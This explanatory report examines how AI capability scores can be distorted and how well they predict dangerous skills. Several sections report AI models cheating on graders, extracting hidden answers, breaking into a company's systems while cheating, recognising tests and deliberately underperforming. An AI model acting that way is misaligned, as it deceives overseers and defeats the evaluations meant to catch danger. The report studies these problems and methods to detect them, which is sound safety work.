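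To measure how near-duplicates in training data affect scores, the researchers used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, because they had found no near-duplicates of it in Olmo's data. They trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained fresh copies on the same examples with 500 replaced by near-duplicates of half the MuSR puzzles. This gave each of those puzzles about as many duplicates as they estimate a typical MBPP problem has in Olmo's data. On the other half of MuSR, which had no duplicates, the copies trained on near-duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained only on ordinary examples, although part of Olmo's gap arose because the copy trained only on ordinary examples got worse during training.

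The contaminated models had therefore learned something about this type of puzzle, not just particular answers. It is less clear whether their general reasoning improved. Olmo did not improve on a control benchmark of detective stories, but its score was close to chance, so this is weak evidence against a general improvement. Outsiders cannot inspect the leading companies' training data, but Spiesberger and colleagues expect it to contain more near-duplicates than Olmo's, because developers now often rephrase text to produce more training data.

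A company can also train for a popular benchmark deliberately. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on half of MuSR, its accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on the puzzles used in training and to 87% on the others, so keeping half the questions secret would not have exposed the training. But such training can also have wider benefits. Training on near-duplicates of MBPP raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend publishing a related control benchmark alongside each headline score, since a gain on the headline benchmark alone suggests narrow training. Epoch AI's comparison of mathematics and programming with WeirdML is a rough version of this check for the whole industry.

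### Exploited graders

A model that works on a computer can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for instance by altering the program that grades it or by finding the hidden answers. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and found that frontier models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) given only the task description. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 22% for a similar audit, and 53% for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both papers report exactly 3,632 cheating runs, so they probably draw on the same experiments and count the tasks differently. The second paper's researchers explicitly asked the models to cheat, so its figures show how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often models cheat without being asked.

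*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an audit of ten agent benchmarks. Nine had flaws in their overall design that made almost all their tasks exploitable.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

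| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR considered none of the estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Using general measures to check a suspicious result is sensible, but a trend cannot rule out a sudden leap, and the other scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating.

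*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned in June that such an improvement could be a bad sign, because models might have learned to evade detection.

A score can also mislead when the model has followed every rule. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that an ordinary search can turn up the answer and invalidate the result. An auditor has to establish what information was available, whether the model used it, and whether that affected the score. The audit for *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, shows how much work this takes. Language models read every run, and people checked each suspected exploit by hand against the model's commands, the instructions and the grader. They still had to leave 11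 borderline cases out of the count.

### Flattering and unflattering test conditions

Developers can change a score without changing the model or the grader, because they choose the test conditions. According to R&D World, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one test by itself and 91.9 in "ultra mode", which divides the work among several subagents. GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0, so the new model's lead was 0.8 or 3.9 points, depending on the mode. Both figures were public, but a company that published only the higher one could truthfully report a lead almost five times as large.

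Selective reporting also inflates scores by favoring lucky results. If a company tries ten equally good setups, and each result has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best result will on average be about 3 points above the true score. Committing to the benchmarks and settings in advance would prevent this.

A company that wants to stay below a threshold can instead test its model under poor conditions. Bringing out a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, can require long computing times, good tools and repeated attempts. Weak elicitation therefore saves money and is easy to mistake for ordinary cost-cutting. The effect can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 with the two harnesses showed. A score can be badly misleading even if nobody lowered it deliberately.

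Developers can also postpone training until after the test. Much of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If a company had its model evaluated before reinforcement learning, the score would be much too low for the final version. A rule based on any capability measure therefore has to require new tests after substantial training. When a company releases a model's weights, others can train it further, so evaluators would have to estimate in advance how much that might help.

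### Models that recognise tests

Sandbagging can come from the model itself. To underperform only in tests, a model would have to recognise them, and there is now strong evidence that models can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier models can often recognise tests, and provides a tool for measuring how recognisable a given test is. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of coding problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude users.

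Recent models are also increasingly able to tell tests of capability from tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor found this when they examined 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests. Models could often tell the difference because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

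A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test, and in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. These experiments mostly concern good and bad conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about capability scores.

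There is more direct evidence that models can underperform when told to. In an experiment described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), researchers asked models to lower their MMLU scores to specific targets. Models better at reasoning and following instructions were more likely to comply. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that frontier models could do badly on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their general performance. Underperforming seems harder for models when they write code. In experiments reported in *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform but then produced correct code.

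None of this shows that current models often sandbag on their own initiative. METR looked for signs of sandbagging in GPT-5 by using AI to review the model's written reasoning and asking OpenAI to answer a checklist. It concluded in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that strategic underperformance was unlikely. That conclusion depends on the written reasoning being a fair record and on OpenAI's answers being accurate.

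Psychologists test for faked memory loss by looking for scores below chance. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 12 or fewer is only about one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The check missed them because they favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding correct answers.

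### What averaging protects against

An average over many benchmarks limits the effect of manipulating a few. With 40 equally weighted benchmarks, raising four of them by 20 points each moves the mean by only

(4 × 20) / 40 = 2 points.

If a company raises or lowers four of 40 benchmark scores by 20 points each, the mean moves by 2 points, and if it does the same to all 40, the mean moves by 20. In practice, though, lowering every score is much easier than raising every score. A company can lower all 40 with a single decision, such as cutting the computing time. To raise all 40, it would have to contaminate, practise for or find a flaw in each benchmark, and practising for 40 varied benchmarks starts to resemble making a more capable model.

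Averaging does less to reduce the effect of accidental contamination, because contamination can affect more than four benchmarks. If near-duplicates of test questions in the training data added 10 points to the scores on half of the benchmarks averaged, the mean would rise by 5 points.

A model that deliberately scores lower on every benchmark looks like a weaker model, unless it loses the same number of points on each. On Epoch AI's curves, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If both scores fell by 20 points, the WeirdML score would match an ECI of about 140 and the ARC-AGI score an ECI of about 146. A model whose ECI was really 140 would have lost far more on ARC-AGI, because that curve is steeper. An auditor would probably dismiss a mismatch between two benchmarks as noise, but might notice a consistent pattern over 40 benchmarks. A model that behaved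 just like a weaker one would produce no mismatch.

### Unexpected gaps

If a model does badly only on dangerous tasks, its general score can reveal this. In the earlier example, a model two standard deviations above average in general ability should score about 1.6 on a dangerous-skill test, with a 95% range from 0.4 to 2.8. A score of 0 would be 2.7 standard errors below the prediction. Fewer than one in 200 models performing at full ability would score that low, so the evaluator would have good reason to investigate.

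The check is much less sensitive to smaller drops. A model with a true score of 1.6 could score 0.6, a whole standard deviation lower, and still be inside the range. Running more tests helps catch a broad drop but also produces more false alarms. A model whose score isn't being held down has a 2.5% chance of falling below the range on one test, and a 22% chance of falling below it on at least one of ten tests if the errors are independent.

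Comparing a model's dangerous-skill score with the score predicted from its general ability works best when the general scores are accurate, similar models have taken the same dangerous-skill test with good elicitation, and the skill normally improves with general ability. The comparison fails if the model underperforms on every test, because the predicted score then falls along with the actual one.

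Even a large and genuine gap can have an innocent cause. A developer might have removed virology papers from the training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge, or trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators can easily identify open refusals by reading the answers, and they can ask for a version without safeguards, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Less obvious cases are harder to identify. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model to stop refusing may remove the open refusals but leave hidden underperformance, and that a failed attempt to delete dangerous knowledge may only conceal it.

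These causes can produce identical scores but imply different risks. A model that never learned virology needs substantial training before it can help an attacker, while one with concealed knowledge might need very little.

### Comparing and auditing the measures

The table compares how each measure could be falsified, with costs that are rough comparisons and not measured prices.

| Measure | Who could falsify it | Raising the score | Lowering the score | How an auditor might notice |
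|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on random programs, such as AIQ | Developer or agent | Practise on sampled programs: cheap | Act at random: free | Other tests show much more ability |
| Prediction loss | Developer | Train on text like the test text: moderate | Distort the probabilities: almost free | Secret text and brief extra training |
| Benchmark averages and indices | Developer or model | A few benchmarks: cheap but little effect. All of them: expensive | Use less computing time or fewer tools: saves money | Control benchmarks, review of the runs, and repeat tests with better tools |
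| Generated task suites | Developer or model | Practise on the generator: moderate | Use less computing time or fewer tools: saves money | Human-written tasks of the same kind |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Developer or model | Train on similar tasks: moderate, but seldom in the developer's interest | Refusals, poor tools or sandbagging: cheap | A gap below the predicted score, and training on a correct example |

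Secret questions are a good defence against contamination, but MuSR showed that practice on similar questions can raise the score almost as much as contamination does. Secret questions also don't reveal hidden ability. Replacing questions that have leaked or become too easy is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

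Outside testers reduce the company's control over the setup and what gets reported, but they depend on the company for access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning as well as the version without safeguards. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR cautioned the public not to rely on the arrangement as formal oversight.

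Testers can also train a model further to see whether hidden ability appears, as Larsen and colleagues proposed for auditing loss. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tried this in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and the other team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours without training the models, the second team had judged only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly, still slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

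Training on a single correct example of the test task restored each sandbagging model to its full score. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. This ambiguity may not matter much for a safety decision, because the score after training is a better estimate of what an attacker could get from the model. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution for now. They caution that they tested only a few models, all on questions with clear answers, and that models made to underperform as these were may be easier to restore than models that sandbag on their own.

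The training example has to come from the test in question, because training on other tasks, where the models were not underperforming, failed to restore their scores. An auditor therefore cannot count on training on harmless benchmarks to bring out a hidden dangerous skill. The auditor can easily supply one correct answer for a multiple-choice virology test, but if the test asks for a complete plan to produce a pathogen, someone would first need to write a plan that works.

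## How well a general score predicts a specific danger

Even if nobody has inflated a model's general score or held it down, and it accurately describes the model's ability across many tasks, an evaluator still has to infer a particular danger from an average. A model that fails at 99 harmful projects but succeeds at one is dangerous because of that one, so danger depends on something closer to a maximum than an average.

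We can infer almost nothing about a model's highest score from its average by arithmetic alone. If a model takes n tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and its average is a, then its highest score is at least a and at most n × a, or 1 if that is smaller. With 40 tasks, an average of 0.30 is compatible with a highest score anywhere from 0.30 to 1. The average rules out a perfect score on any task only if it is below 1/40. These limits apply only to tasks included in the average, and harmful tasks are seldom included.

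This calculation lets every score vary freely, but language models' scores mostly rise together. If skill at virology or hacking followed general ability closely enough, a model with a modest average would almost never have a dangerously high score in either, and the gap between mean and maximum would hardly matter in practice. Researchers can measure how closely dangerous skills follow general ability.

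### Evidence that dangerous skills follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave 26 chat models a general score, the first principal component of their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. It compared this score with the models' results on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The rank correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The paper reports them as negative because it counts knowing less as safer. The amount of computation used in training predicted WMDP results about as well, with correlations of 0.911, 0.830 and 0.857.

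These correlations are high, but WMDP measures a limited kind of ability. It consists of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions, which *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes as benign in themselves. Several of the ordinary benchmarks are also multiple-choice tests of knowledge, so some of the correlation may come from the shared format.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to predict how well models act as agents, which is closer to what evaluators worry about. They found that three components captured about 97% of the variation in the benchmark scores of 77 models. They then fitted

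ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α,

where p is a model's score on the new test, each S is its position on one component, and the data determine the βs and α. After fitting the formula to weaker models, they used it to predict the results of the top 10% on two agent benchmarks. The predictions were accurate, but the top 10% consisted of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

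Ruan and colleagues had much better evidence for harmless skills such as multiplication and unscrambling words. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions held up well, so the approach is sound for some abilities. Programming skill had a lot of weight in the predictions for agent benchmarks, which suggests that a forecast of laboratory skill would need different weights. Kearns got better predictions on unseen benchmarks with a method that separates model size from ability.

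*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of predicting benchmark scores, using 38 models and always testing on later models than the ones in the fit. General scores predicted the results better than training computation or release date did. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points with the first principal component and 8.0 with Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers, compared with 10.2 with training computation and 14.6 with release date.

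Pimpale and colleagues then forecast results on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. They expected the best models to score 55% with simple tools and 66% with better ones by January 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, essentially saturated the benchmark. That was three months after the forecast date, a long time in this field, so it isn't a clean test of the forecast. They had also warned that their forecast might be too low, because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer. But for a safety evaluator, underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them.

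For autonomy, the best comparison is with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained about 75% of the variation in horizons on test data, a correlation of about 0.87. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and its component benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Each benchmark helps determine the ECI, which raises the correlation, so 0.9 is a generous estimate of how strongly the ECI correlates with a dangerous skill it leaves out.

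### The miss rate

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves room for many dangerous models with unremarkable general scores. To see how many, suppose that general ability and some hazardous ability both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is r. Among models with a general score of g, hazardous ability then has a mean of r × g and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). If a model is dangerous when its hazardous ability exceeds 1, the chance that it is dangerous is

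1 − Φ((1 − r × g)/√(1 − r²)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

With r = 0.9 and g = 0.5, the expected hazardous ability is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.436. The danger line is 1.26 standard deviations above the expected value, so the chance of crossing it is about 10%. The table repeats the calculation for other values. Its last column gives the share of all dangerous models that a threshold at a general score of 1 would miss.

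| Correlation | Chance of danger at general score 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8% | 18% | 34% | 47% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 16% | 37% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 10% | 41% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 5% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.99 | almost 0% | 0.02% | 47% | 9% |

At a correlation of 0.9, a threshold that looks well placed would miss more than a quarter of the dangerous models. Reducing that share to 5% without moving the threshold would require a correlation above 0.996, far higher than the ECI's correlation with any of its own benchmarks.

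The other option is to lower the threshold. If the correlation is 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 on the general score would miss only about 6% of dangerous models, but it would flag 31% of all models, and about half of those would not be dangerous. This trade-off may be worthwhile if a flag leads to a week of extra testing, but not if it stops a release.

These figures are for a single danger. If there are five, and a model's ability on each departs from its general ability independently, a model with a general score of 0.5 has a 42% chance of exceeding the danger line on at least one. This is again the gap between mean and maximum, and it appears even though every individual correlation is high. The actual chance is probably lower than 42% because the departures probably overlap somewhat. A model that is unusually good at programming, for example, might exceed expectations on several dangers at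 once.

### How much data a regulator would need

A regulator would have to estimate the correlation from existing models. With 26 models and an observed correlation of 0.875, as in the biology result of Ren and colleagues, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.74 to 0.94. The miss rate for a threshold at 1 could then be from 21% to 44%. With 100 models and an observed correlation of 0.9, the range would narrow to between 0.85 and 0.93. But it would be hard to find 100 suitable models, since many are modified copies of others and add little independent information.

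*FUSE* (2026) compared 12 models on hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, defence against harmful requests, and the severity of the harm in their answers. Knowledge and severity had a correlation of 0.47, with a 95% range from −0.22 to 0.85. With only 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant, so the result is compatible with a strong relationship or none.

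A regulator could count misses directly instead of relying on the correlation and the normal curves. To be 95% confident that a threshold misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, the regulator would need to test it on 59 independent dangerous models without a single miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If about 16% of models are dangerous, as in the example, finding 59 would take about 370 models, but the threshold is meant to let the regulator act before there are that many.

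Correlations from old samples also overstate how well a general score separates the strongest models. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any test would put those two in the right order. If a regulator looks only at models whose general scores are u times as spread out as the original sample's, the correlation among them becomes

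u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

A correlation of 0.9 across all models falls to 0.57 among models whose general scores have one-third the standard deviation. The relationship between general and hazardous ability hasn't changed, and general scores still predict hazardous ability with the same error. But that error is now large compared with the differences between the models the regulator has to judge.

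### When new models depart from the trend

All these calculations assume that new models resemble old ones, an assumption recently tested in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

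Epoch AI found similar jumps with its cyber index, which now adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general index's data, according to *Domain-specific ECI*. An early version, based on about 15 cyber benchmarks, put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was another very large leap, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

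These models departed from a trend over time, but their general scores may not have been misleading. A general threshold can still flag a model that is equally far ahead in general ability. Epoch AI also scales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the cyber index can show a sudden jump in hacking skill, but not whether that skill has improved faster than other skills over several years.

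In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The break-in was practical evidence that the cyber tests had been measuring real hacking ability. Epoch AI argues that this capability should not have surprised anyone, although the details would have been hard to predict. As evidence, Epoch cites results from hacking tests, such as taking over simulated company networks, rather than general scores.

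Even within cybersecurity, a model can improve at one skill without improving at another. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance at exploiting known flaws, but is less sure how much better it was at finding them. In a trial by the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Organisations using Mythos Preview reported many more flaws, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them. An attacker usually needs both skills, so even a score specific to cybersecurity can obscure an important difference between them.

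Some departures from a general score are regular enough to correct for. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores predicted. An evaluator could add a fixed adjustment for each developer, but it would need updating as developers' priorities change. The mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so an adjustment based on earlier models would already have been wrong.

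### Systems that a general score would not catch

Biological models trained on DNA, proteins or chemical molecules are the clearest case of a danger that a general score can miss. They may be unable to answer a history question or write a program, so most general benchmarks cannot give them a meaningful score. They could still be dangerous because they predict how biological molecules behave. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework under which such models are tested separately. The company first compares their predictions with new research, then examines whether they could help design harmful substances. For language models, it uses biology questions and uplift trials. The company evidently did not expect one kind of test to cover both kinds of model.

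Small language models with specialised training do get a general score, but it can be misleading. Epoch AI publishes models' ECI scores alongside their results on individual benchmarks, which include GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Parameters | ECI | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 104.4 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 104.2 | 66% |

The ECI alone would have predicted nearly the same results. School mathematics is harmless, but further training could produce a similar gap in a harmful skill. That training could also happen after a model's release, in which case the published general score would describe a version the attacker no longer uses. Small models can already be useful in narrow parts of security work. The startup AISLE says that some small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos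 Preview, although recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it.

The same model can perform differently with different tools, as GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses showed. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools. The best public system known to use the same model scored 62.2%, with more computing time and prompts designed for each stage of the work. A general score should therefore apply to a model together with specified tools, and evaluators would need to repeat the measurement when better tools appear.

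Removing a model's safeguards changes its compliance with dangerous requests more than its knowledge. Models rarely refuse ordinary benchmark questions, so the general score could stay almost the same while the model became much more useful to an attacker. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* therefore tests open-weight models separately for knowledge, using WMDP, and for compliance, using a set of dangerous requests.

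General ability appears to predict compliance and other dangerous behaviour poorly. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to behave dangerously in biological, chemical, cyber and self-proliferation scenarios. The correlation between the models' Elo ratings and how safely they behaved was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the models most inclined to behave dangerously, but Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much safer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* likewise found that models' hazardous biological knowledge seemed unrelated to their refusal rates.

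This weak relationship matters less for models with downloadable weights, since an attacker may be able to remove the refusals. Evaluators should judge the danger of those models by what they can do. When people can use a model only through a company's servers, the safeguards are part of the system, so two models with equal general scores could pose very different risks.

### Profiles instead of a single number

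One way to keep more information is to give each model a score for every major ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, do this with 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of natural science. Their method has four steps:

1. A written rubric for each scale describes how much a question demands of that ability, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more.
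2. GPT-4o applies the rubrics to 16,108 questions covering 63 tasks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.
3. The tested model answers the questions. For each scale, a curve relates its success rate to the level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more of some other ability. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.
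4. A separate program learns from the model's results to predict whether it will get a new question right, given the question's demands.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability score of 4.3 in natural science. Adding harder questions to the set would lower the model's average accuracy but should leave its ability score roughly unchanged. Unlike a factor score or an ECI value, the ability score also doesn't depend on other models' results.

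A profile also keeps a model's strengths from hiding a weakness. In a weighted sum, high scores on some abilities can offset a low score on another, even when the task depends on that one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability (2.25) is well above the task's average demand (1.25), but the model will probably fail because the task requires a 4 in the second ability and the model has a 2.

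Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models, using a measure called AUROC. It is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The averages, which give more weight to the more accurate models, were:

| Questions to predict | AUROC from the demand ratings |
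|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 |

A model's average accuracy scores 0.5 on this measure because it assigns the same chance of success to every question, so it is a weak baseline. A better baseline is a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to predict success from the text of each question. It did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks, slightly worse on new tasks (0.79) and much worse on new benchmarks. The demand ratings therefore capture something that carries over to unfamiliar material.

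However, a dangerous task would usually be unlike the training data, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure. At that level, the program puts one in four pairs of questions in the wrong order. The fall from 0.84 was largest for reasoning models, the strongest in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a lack of varied data, including too few questions that those models get wrong. They expect better coverage to improve the predictions, and this is plausible but not yet shown.

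The 18 scales would need additions before anyone used them to judge danger. The natural science scale covers fields from astronomy to ecology, so a model could score well on it without knowing much virology. The questions are all text, and few require a model to act over many steps. Zhou and colleagues designed the system so that others can add scales, including ones for behaviour that affects safety.

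Profiles could let evaluators predict whether a model can complete a dangerous task without asking it to carry the task out. Evaluators would rate the demands of each step in a threat scenario and compare them with the model's abilities. But to check these predictions, they would need real results on at least some of the steps, and those have to come from dangerous-capability evaluations.

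## General measures as triggers in company policies and law

How much error is acceptable in a threshold depends on what happens to the models above and below it. A general score that misses a quarter of dangerous models would be a bad basis for releasing models, but it might be good enough for choosing which ones to test. Legislators and companies already use general measures this way. The laws use the amount of training computation, and Anthropic tracks the slope of its own capability index.

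### Three jobs for a threshold

The easiest use of a general capability measure is to select models for dangerous-capability evaluations. A false alarm wastes some weeks of testing, but a miss is worse because nobody examines the model again before its release. The cutoff should therefore be low, and it doesn't matter much if half the models above it turn out to be harmless.

Deciding whether a company may release a model is harder, because both errors have serious consequences. After a false alarm, the company withholds a useful model from everyone, including people who would have used it to repair software. A miss gives attackers access, which nobody can undo once they have downloaded the weights. The company also can't tell from a general score which safeguards would make the release acceptable.

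A threshold can also trigger a slowdown in AI development as a whole. A general measure suits this use better, because the worry is that AI will improve faster than people can learn to control it, so nobody has to infer a particular danger from an average. But a false alarm could delay a whole industry, and competitors have to trust the measure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* reports that Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

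A simple calculation relates the costs of the two errors to the cutoff. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous model, and F the cost of acting against a harmless one. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F/(F + M).

If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as testing a harmless one, evaluators should test any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, that includes every model of average general ability or better. If withholding a harmless model is a third as bad as releasing a dangerous one, the cutoff for withholding is a 25% chance of being dangerous, which corresponds to a general score of about 0.8.

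Some rules avoid the problem by making false alarms less burdensome. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Because the wait applies to every new frontier model, no index is needed to decide when to wait, but someone still has to define "new frontier model".

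### Training compute in the law

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. For an ordinary language model this is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A company can work this out before training begins, when the model has no loss or benchmark scores to measure. An inspector can compare the answer with the company's chips and electricity bills.

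The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. If the model is treated as posing systemic risk, the developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

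Compute is only a presumption, however. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ after considering a list of other criteria:

- the number of parameters, and the size and quality of the training data
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
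- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and how readily it learns new tasks
- the number of users, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The list therefore allows the use of a capability index or an ability profile, and the Commission can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks. The mention of biological sequences matters because a specialised biological model may need far less compute than a chatbot. But the Act doesn't specify how to combine the criteria, so a developer whose model is below the compute threshold can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate the model.

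California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the EU AI Act's. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing a model above the threshold, a developer must publish a report on it. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law uses a general measure to decide which developers must report, and lets companies set their own dangerous-capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports such state laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

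Kaplan has since reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's law doesn't count a model below that threshold as a "frontier model", even if it is the most capable model in the world. Anthropic still has duties as a company if it has trained any model above the threshold, and it publishes system cards anyway. But a less careful company could release an equally capable model without having to report on it to the state. Kaplan's figure doesn't show whether the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would miss these models too, since a model under 10²⁶ may still exceed it.

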